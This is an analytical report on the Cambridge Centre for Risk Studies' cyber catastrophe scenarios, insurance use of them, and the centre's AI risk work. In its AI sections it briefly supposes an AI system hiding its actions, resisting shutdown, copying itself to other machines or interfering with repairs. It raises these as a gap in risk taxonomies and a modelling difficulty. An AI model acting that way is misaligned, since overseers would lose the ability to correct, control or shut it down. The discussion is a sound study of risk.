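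The largest item depends on an optional part of a firm's property insurance, the suppliers extension, which pays when a utility fails. Lloyd's reported about 40,000 sites in the region worth $50m or more, and the researchers assumed that 95% of them had this cover. Smaller sites typically lack it. Firms with the extension usually have to bear their own losses for the first 28 days, or less commonly the first 7 or 14, and most large sites have backup generators that keep them running for part of that time. Many therefore have power again before their insurance starts to pay. Some policies also exclude malicious cyber attacks, or failures more than about ten miles away.

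These limits explain much of the gap between claims and economic loss, and the way the researchers measured the loss explains more of it. GDP lost over five years includes the effects of weak confidence and cancelled investment on firms that never had a power cut, and ordinary property insurance does not cover losses from a slow economy. The two-week claims equal roughly a third of the direct loss of $60.9bn. This comparison is loose because the claims include legal costs and broken machinery, but it shows that the "91% uninsured" figure depends heavily on which measure of loss is used.

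The researchers also designed the attack so that insurers would have to pay. They included fires and explosions because property policies usually cover those. They left the attackers unidentified so that the US government would not certify the attack as terrorism. Certification could have brought in a federal scheme that reimburses insurers for most of their losses. An attack that stopped the generators without burning them might have cost the economy nearly as much but insurers far less.

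Many property policies at the time neither included nor excluded cyber attacks, so an insurer could be exposed to them without having charged for the risk. The industry calls this silent cyber. The team estimated that if insurers lost the disputes over such wording, the two-week total would rise by at least $5.5bn, or about a quarter. They expected claims to increase in 32 lines of insurance. This result, which does not depend on Austrian electricity prices, was probably the most useful one in the report for an underwriter.

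### Ransomware and ports

In CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019), criminals send an email that appears to come from the recipient's payroll department. The email carries ransomware, which locks a computer's files until the owner pays, and forwards itself to everyone in the victim's address book. Within a day the ransomware has locked nearly 30 million devices. The centre wrote the scenario for CyRiM, a Singapore-based research project on cyber insurance led by Nanyang Technological University, with Lloyd's among its funders.

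The mildest version of the attack affects one operating system and costs the world economy $85bn. The cost rises to $159bn if the attack works on two, and to $193bn in the worst version, which also wipes backups. The criminals collect between $1.14bn and $2.78bn, so more than 98% of the damage is lost business and repair work. CyRiM put insurance claims at $10bn to $27bn, so a single attack could use up several years of worldwide premiums for explicit cyber cover, which were about $6.4bn in 2019.

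In the companion scenario, *Shen attack*, a virus scrambles the cargo records of up to 15 ports in Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and China. The ports close for up to a week while staff check containers by hand. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Shen attack cyber risk scenario* estimates losses of $40.8bn to $109.8bn. Lloyd's *Shen Attack* (2019) reports that 92% of the cost is uninsured in the worst version, a gap of $101bn. On the centre's numbers, indirect losses in Europe and North America together come to less than $0.9bn, under 1% of the total, although Lloyd's called the damage global.

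### The peer-reviewed study

The centre's researchers started work in July 2015 on a scenario in which a cyber attack hits Britain's electricity network. The people they consulted thought that local substations, which pass power on to towns and districts, were easier targets than the better guarded control rooms. That December, while the team was writing up its results, attackers blacked out part of Ukraine by switching off about 30 substations. It was the first known blackout caused by a cyber attack, and good evidence that substations were a realistic target.

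The 2016 industry report from this project put the loss to the British economy at £49bn to £442bn over five years, according to ITRC, the infrastructure research consortium that collaborated on it. The later journal article, *Stochastic Counterfactual Risk Analysis for the Vulnerability Assessment of Cyber‐Physical Attacks* (Oughton, Ralph and colleagues, 2019), is more restrained. It starts from the attack in Ukraine, where seven of the affected substations were of the larger, high-voltage type, and examines what would happen if attackers disabled four, seven or 14 such substations in London and the surrounding regions for 24 hours.

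There are 252 of these substations and about 12 trillion ways to choose seven of them, so the team had a computer pick sets at random, count the people each set would cut off, and rank the results. Half of the seven-substation attacks affected more than about 500,000 people, and the worst 1% affected at least 800,000. A typical attack on 14 substations affected nearly a million, so the number of substations mattered more than which ones the attackers hit. Oughton and colleagues concluded that a network company trying to protect the public should spread its security spending fairly evenly, with extra for the few sites that also supply other vital services. In one case, the failure of sewage works affected 3.9 million people, far more than had lost electricity.

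This is a better design than a single story because the real event limits what the researchers can invent, and the spread of results shows how much depends on luck. It still doesn't estimate the probability of an attack, and the researchers chose 14 substations by doubling the Ukrainian number. The publicity was less careful than the article. Cambridge Judge Business School (2019) announced that "even a relatively small attack" would likely affect 1.5 million people, but the highest figure in the article is 1.45 million, for an unusually bad draw in the largest of the three attacks.

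### What insurers did with the work

Most of the public evidence that insurers used these scenarios comes from a case study that the University of Cambridge submitted to the 2021 research assessment to win credit for the influence of its research. The case study relied on letters from Pool Re, RMS, Lloyd's and Lockheed Martin, which had all worked with the centre. The letters are good evidence that these organisations used the research but weaker evidence of how much difference it made.

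The centre's most practical product was the Cyber Insurance Exposure Data Schema, a common format for recording cyber policies, published in 2016. An insurer has to know what it has sold before it can work out its accumulation risk, and in the mid-2010s insurers recorded their cyber policies in different ways. The centre's *Technology and space* page describes the schema as an open standard, developed with RMS after consulting the industry. An insurer using it can sort its policies by the kinds of loss they cover, apply a scenario, and add up what it would owe.

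RMS built this into a commercial model, which it launched the same year with scenarios from the centre for five kinds of attack. RMS told the university that insurers responsible for 60% of explicit cyber cover licensed the model. The university added that this had "resulted in" $3bn of premiums. The figure seems to be the total premium of the insurers that used the model, many of which would have sold cyber policies anyway. Coburn was working for both RMS and the centre at the time.

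Pool Re extended its terrorism cover to cyber attacks in 2018. The centre had published a report the year before on how terrorists could use computers to damage factories and commercial buildings, and Pool Re said the report had helped to persuade the Treasury. The extension let policyholders claim on a fund of more than £6bn after such an attack.

Lloyd's made the most direct use of a scenario. According to the university, Lloyd's adopted *Business Blackout* as a stress test on which every syndicate had to report each year. In the letter that the university quotes, Lloyd's says only that the market "uses the Scenarios" in managing its cyber exposure. This evidence describes the position in 2021, and Lloyd's may no longer require a scenario written in 2015. A shared test is useful even if its total is inaccurate, because when every syndicate works out its losses from the same blackout, Lloyd's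 can see which ones are unusually exposed and how much the whole market would owe.

### Forty billion, a trillion, and ten

Real cyber attacks have cost far less than those in the scenarios. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* that the catastrophes predicted since at least 2010 had not happened. The worst period he cites is six weeks in 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks together caused over $10bn of damage. The mildest version of the attack in *Bashe attack* would cost about eight times as much, and the mildest version in *Business Blackout* more than 20 times as much.

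*Bashe attack* is close enough to WannaCry for a more exact comparison. CyRiM reported that WannaCry infected more than 300,000 devices and cost businesses an estimated $8bn, or up to about $27,000 per device. The imagined attack infects 100 times as many devices and costs about $2,800 for each. The scenario is extreme because of its spread, while its cost per device, if anything, looks low. WannaCry's makers exploited a weakness that already had a fix, and someone stopped the infection by registering a web address for $10.69. The centre's researchers assumed criminals skilled enough to avoid those mistakes. A sceptic can fairly reply that real criminals do make mistakes, and that a scenario without any leaves out something that has helped keep losses down.

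In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. Though accidental, the outage showed that one trusted supplier could disable airlines, banks and hospitals on the same morning, much as the Sybil team had warned. It did not test the most damaging part of their scenario, in which Sybil's customers go on trusting corrupted data for more than a year. The CrowdStrike crashes were obvious, and the company withdrew the update within hours.

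None of this refutes a 1-in-200-year estimate. An event with a 0.5% chance each year has an 86% chance of not happening in 30 years. Thirty years without the event are strong evidence only against annual chances of roughly 1 in 10 or more, because at 1 in 10 that would happen about 4% of the time.

The record is more informative about a set of scenarios than about any one of them. Suppose researchers claim that ten independent cyber catastrophes each have a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year. The probability that none happens in 30 years is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, so 30 years without one would be strong evidence against the estimates as a set, though it would not show which were wrong. The early years should count for less, since a company in 1996 had much less to lose from a computer failure. Smaller events can also test the assumptions inside a scenario. Each ransomware outbreak gives evidence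 on how far such attacks spread, how quickly firms recover and which claims insurers pay.

Martin's explanation for the quiet gives another reason to doubt a single annual probability. He argues that the most destructive operations take years of preparation and rare skills, although AI is making them easier. The states capable of them, he says, hold back because they fear the response. On this view, an attack on the American grid is very unlikely in most years and much more likely during a war over Taiwan. An average of 1 in 200 would then be too high in peacetime and far too low in a crisis. It would also mislead insurers about what they would owe, because most policies exclude acts of war and the attackers in *Business Blackout* are never identified.

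## What the centre has done on artificial intelligence

The centre has discussed artificial intelligence (AI) publicly since 2017, and the longest chapter of its 2025 taxonomy of digital risks is about AI. It has also held panels on who controls AI, published student research on dependence on cloud computing, and begun to use AI for political forecasting. It has produced cyber attack scenarios with loss figures, but no AI catastrophe scenario with such figures was found.

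### From a workshop to a research theme

In February 2017 the centre hosted a two-day workshop on AI and robotics with UNICRI, the United Nations' crime and justice research institute. Journalists, academics and others from 20 countries attended, according to UNICRI's *Understanding the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2017). The centre's programme, *Risks and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2017), shows that outside speakers led the AI sessions, including one on AI and the future of humanity, while the centre's own three talks were about cyber risk.

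Later that month Michelle Tuveson wrote a blog post for the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, *Artificial Intelligence in the Not-So-Distant Future* (2017). She thought machines would probably replace "a large proportion of human workers" eventually, and compared the likely effect on some towns to that of the collapse of British coal mining in the 1980s.

AI was also a topic at the centre's *8th Risk Summit (2017)* that June. Speakers from the Financial Times and McKinsey covered AI and automation, while the centre's researchers presented work on hackers, cloud failures and city risk. By the following year the centre had a research area called "Risks and the Digital Economy", which is listed in both its *Research and Activities Prospectus 2018* and the 2019 edition. A session with almost the same name at the *9th Risk Summit (2018)* opened with three talks on cyber risk.

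### Ninety-three digital risks

Kevin Tang, a research associate, led the work on the centre's *Cambridge Taxonomy of Digital Technology Risks* (2025), which Risilience supported. His team sorted new technologies by whether they save labour (AI and robotics), save time (connected devices and fast data processing) or create markets (technologies such as biotechnology and new materials). The team derived three themes from these groups: AI and automation, connectivity and cyber attack, and semiconductors and their supply chains.

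The last step follows only loosely, because semiconductors are not among the team's original examples of market-creating technologies, and biotechnology, which is one of them, has no chapter. But the semiconductor chapter has the report's best evidence that one shared input can stop an industry. A chip shortage kept carmakers from building 9.5 million vehicles in 2021 and another 3 million in 2022, and they lost about $500bn in sales. That is about $40,000 a vehicle, which is plausible.

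The team kept the six classes of the centre's 2019 business taxonomy and wrote new risk types for them. These are some of the definitions, shortened:

| Class | Risk type | What the researchers mean by it |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Extreme swings in markets | AI trading tools detect small price movements and magnify them |
| Financial | De-industrialisation | Automation removes poor countries' advantage in cheap labour, and factories return to rich ones |
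| Geopolitical | Easier and longer wars | Automated weapons lower the cost and risk of using force |
| Technology | Less human supervision | Staff are slow to notice small errors by robots, which then cause serious accidents |
| Environmental | Misallocation of food | An AI system that plans distribution overlooks one factor or gives another too much weight |
| Social | Automation of most jobs | AI reduces employment at every level of skill |
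| Governance | More uniform behaviour | Systems designed to hold consumers' attention steer them towards the same content |

The researchers report a total of 139 risk types, but their appendix defines only 93. Their description of the method twice mentions "climate transition risks", the subject of another of the centre's taxonomies, so the figure of 139 may have come from that taxonomy.

None of the 93 definitions covers an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions, for example by hiding what it has done or resisting shutdown. The nearest entries, on accidents and bad measurements, describe a machine making a mistake or a person relying on it too much. The entries on infectious disease cover AI's use in diagnosis and drug research, but not its use to design a pathogen. Those on cyber attack list greater connectivity and bigger data centres as causes, but not attackers' use of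 AI to break in.

These are serious gaps in a checklist. A company that compared its own list of risks with this one would be prompted to think about robots in its factory, but not about what an AI agent might do with the passwords and payment systems it can use.

### Does AI displace workers?

In the AI chapter, the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies describes a "wide-ranging expert consensus" that AI helps workers become more efficient and does not displace them. The only source for this is a Forbes article from February 2025. Three pages later, the researchers cite a poll in which 30–40% of leading economists agreed that AI would increase long-term unemployment, and write that generative AI is already displacing administrators, paralegals and accountants. Tuveson, who in 2017 had expected widespread replacement of workers, is one of the report's five named researchers.

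Tang's team tries to reconcile these statements by separating generative AI from AI that automates work. It treats generative AI as a platform whose effects depend on what people build on it. But the team's own examples contradict this distinction, because it lists translation, writing and coding, which generative AI does, among the skilled tasks newly open to automation.

Some of the evidence is also too old. The researchers claim that nobody had yet observed generative AI raising productivity or displacing workers, and cite papers from 2018 and 2020. Their chart of jobs created and lost comes from another 2018 paper. All three papers are older than ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. On the page after the claim, they cite a 2023 experiment on the productivity effects of generative AI.

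The report's American wage data are more useful. From 1947 to 1987, wages grew almost entirely because of productivity. From 1987 to 2017, wages lagged behind productivity, and changes in the tasks people did reduced the demand for labour. The researchers read this as support for a model in which technology benefits the highly educated. The data fit better with another model they describe, in which automation removes tasks and new kinds of work replace them, because in the later period the new work did not keep up with the losses. The data stop before generative AI, so they cannot show how it is affecting jobs. A count of redundancies would not settle that either, since a firm can also shrink by not replacing people who leave.

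Job displacement is presented as a much more serious risk in the appendix than in the sentence about consensus. The appendix includes social unrest, pressure on pensions, and falling prices caused by unemployment. A company using the report would do better to plan from the appendix.

### Who controls the computers

The centre returned to AI at its annual symposium on 18 June 2026. The centre's *Cambridge Risk Symposium 2026* (2026), written by the researcher María Fernanda Lammoglia Cobo, summarises the discussions. It includes almost no data and does not attribute arguments to particular speakers, so it is evidence of the centre's interests but not of the size of the risks.

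Ruben Schaubroeck of McKinsey, which has a seat on the centre's advisory board, gave the keynote on sovereign AI, according to the symposium's programme. Sovereign AI means a country's control over the data, models and computers that its AI depends on. The discussion covered Europe's strength in research, its shortage of computing capacity, and the concentration risk when governments and firms all rely on a few cloud companies. *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, counters that a country can have sovereign AI without a sovereign cloud. That may be true of control over the model, but a model that runs only on a foreign company's machines will still stop working if those machines are shut down.

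Tang led a panel on AI and robotics. Its speakers argued that power now comes more from controlling systems such as chip supply, computing and energy than from territory alone. Participants on another panel warned that AI lets propagandists tailor a message to each person, which makes a campaign harder to detect. They thought fact-checking was too slow and preferred to trace where a message came from and who had paid to spread it.

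Tim Less, the centre's senior advisor on geopolitics, led that panel. He is also developing a programme that uses AI to build models for forecasting political risk, according to the centre, which describes the programme's aim but reports no results. An AI model trained on accounts of a past war may appear to predict it, so Less would need to publish forecasts before the events to show whether the method works.

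### The state as tenant

The symposium summary also mentions prize-winning research on cloud dependency, without naming the author. The description fits *The State as Tenant* (Commuri, 2026), an essay by a Cambridge master's student in politics. The centre and McKinsey award the £3,000 prize each year to a Cambridge postgraduate. The 2025 winner wrote about the risks of AI-generated text, according to *Launch of the 2026 Cambridge* (Ralph, 2025).

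Commuri argues that governments have become tenants of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together hold 63% of the cloud market. A government that runs its tax or benefits system on these companies' computers cannot repair them itself. In October 2025 a fault at an Amazon data centre in Virginia disrupted payments at Lloyds Banking Group and put Britain's online tax service out of action for 15 hours.

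Commuri measures this exposure by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: the share of essential government functions on commercial clouds, the largest provider's share of the government's cloud use, and the difficulty of switching. Britain scores 0.65 × 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.27, Denmark 0.38 and India 0.06. The inputs are Commuri's own estimates, but they support the point that a country can have advanced digital services and still be badly placed to survive an outage.

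One of the essay's conclusions contradicts its formula. Commuri writes that a country scoring above 0.50 must act on at least two of the three factors. But a country with 0.8 on each factor scores 0.51, and it could cut that to 0.19 just by reducing its difficulty of switching to 0.3. That would move it down two of Commuri's four categories.

The dollar figures are weaker. Commuri estimates that a major outage costs up to $55m an hour, and that there were more than 150 hours of significant outages in a year. Multiplying the two gives about $8bn, yet Commuri puts American "GDP-at-risk" at $55bn for 2025. Commuri describes the $55bn as a measure of activity that depends on the cloud, not a forecast of losses, but also writes that a fifth of the American economy depends on the cloud, which would be about $6trn. Despite the similar name, the $55bn is not comparable with the centre's GDP@Risk.

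### What an AI catastrophe scenario would need

The centre may have written a costed AI scenario without publishing it. It does private work for companies, and three of the nine scenarios in the Lloyd's series were still unpublished in December 2024. Even if it has not, its cyber work already contains much of what it would need to write one.

In a scenario triggered by a faulty update that disables a widely used AI model, the researchers would have to estimate how many firms use the model, how much output each loses without it, and how long the failure lasts. In a hypothetical country that produces $10bn a day, firms responsible for 30% of that output might need AI for essential work. If 40% of those firms (by output) used the same model and lost a quarter of their output when it stopped, the loss would be $10bn × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25 = $0.3bn a day, or $3bn over ten days.

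If a rival model ran in the same data centres and the two together served 70% of these firms, a failure of the data centres would raise the ten-day loss to $5.25bn. The researchers would miss this if they counted each AI company's customers separately, so they would need to know which models share a cloud provider, a chip supplier or a piece of software. The Sybil scenario, about a flaw in a widely used database, is based on the same kind of dependence. *Business Blackout* shows how to calculate the loss when a service returns gradually.

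The hardest input to estimate is the share of output a firm loses. Some firms could switch to a different AI model within an hour, whereas electricity users cannot quickly change grids. Other firms will have built their work around one model, or dismissed the staff who used to do it by hand, and could take months to recover.

An AI model could also keep running and give subtly wrong answers, or write the same security flaw into thousands of companies' software. The Sybil team handled a similar problem by varying how long the error stayed hidden. An AI system acting against its operators would be much harder to model. In *Business Blackout* the attackers do their damage and engineers then repair it, so the researchers can estimate a recovery time. If an AI system copied itself to other machines or interfered with the repairs, the researchers would have no sound basis for that estimate.

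There is also very little history from which to estimate a probability. ChatGPT appeared roughly four years ago, and four years without such a catastrophe are strong evidence only against annual probabilities above about 53% (at 53%, the chance of four years without one is 0.47⁴ ≈ 5%). Those years are also a poor guide to current risk, because firms rely on AI far more now than they did when ChatGPT appeared.

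Researchers could instead break the event into steps. They might put the chance of a dangerous fault in a given year at 20%, the chance that testing misses it at 10%, and the chance that engineers cannot reverse it within a day at 5%. These invented figures multiply to 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. Smaller failures would provide some evidence for each step, but if every estimate were three times too low, the answer would be 27 times too low. Estimates of what a company would lose if the event happened, for several possible durations, would therefore be more useful to it than a single expected loss.

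### Do the old cyber probabilities still hold?

AI also affects the centre's published cyber scenarios. Attackers and defenders now use it to find software flaws, but the centre wrote its five long scenarios before this was possible on anything like today's scale.

Suppose, as a simple model, that ten groups are capable of a catastrophic attack, each has a 0.1% chance of trying in a given year, and half of all attempts succeed. The annual probability is about 10 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.5%, or 1 in 200. If AI increases the number of capable groups to 50, the probability rises to about 2.5%, or 1 in 40. If defenders also use AI and cut the success rate to 10%, it returns to 1 in 200.

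The newcomers might also be more willing to attack. Ciaran Martin argues that capable states hold back because they fear the response, but this applies less well to criminals, who may expect not to be caught. A tenfold increase in willingness would matter as much as a tenfold increase in the number of groups.

The number of flaws that AI finds cannot settle the question, because the count also rises when a defender finds a flaw and fixes it, which makes the software safer. The time between discovery and repair is a better guide, since the makers of WannaCry exploited a weakness that already had a fix. Some of the centre's scenarios hardly depend on finding flaws. The Sybil attack, for example, starts with an insider. The older probabilities therefore need a new estimate for each scenario, rather than a single multiplier for AI.

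### Where GDP fails as a measure

GDP@Risk, the centre's measure of lost output, would work reasonably well for an AI outage, but it could count the displacement of workers, one of the main concerns in the centre's AI chapter, as a gain. If firms replace staff with AI and produce more, GDP rises even if wages fall and many people lose their livelihoods.

The formula does not work for human extinction. The 279 cities in the centre's 2019 index produced about $37trn a year, so if everyone died, the five-year loss would be about $185trn, ignoring growth. At a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss would be about $18bn, less than half of the $40bn that the index gives for cyber attack. The formula would also give a loss of $185trn if nobody died but all production stopped for five years and then recovered fully.

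The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also at Cambridge, studies dangers that could cause civilisation to collapse or humanity to die out, and has included AI among them.
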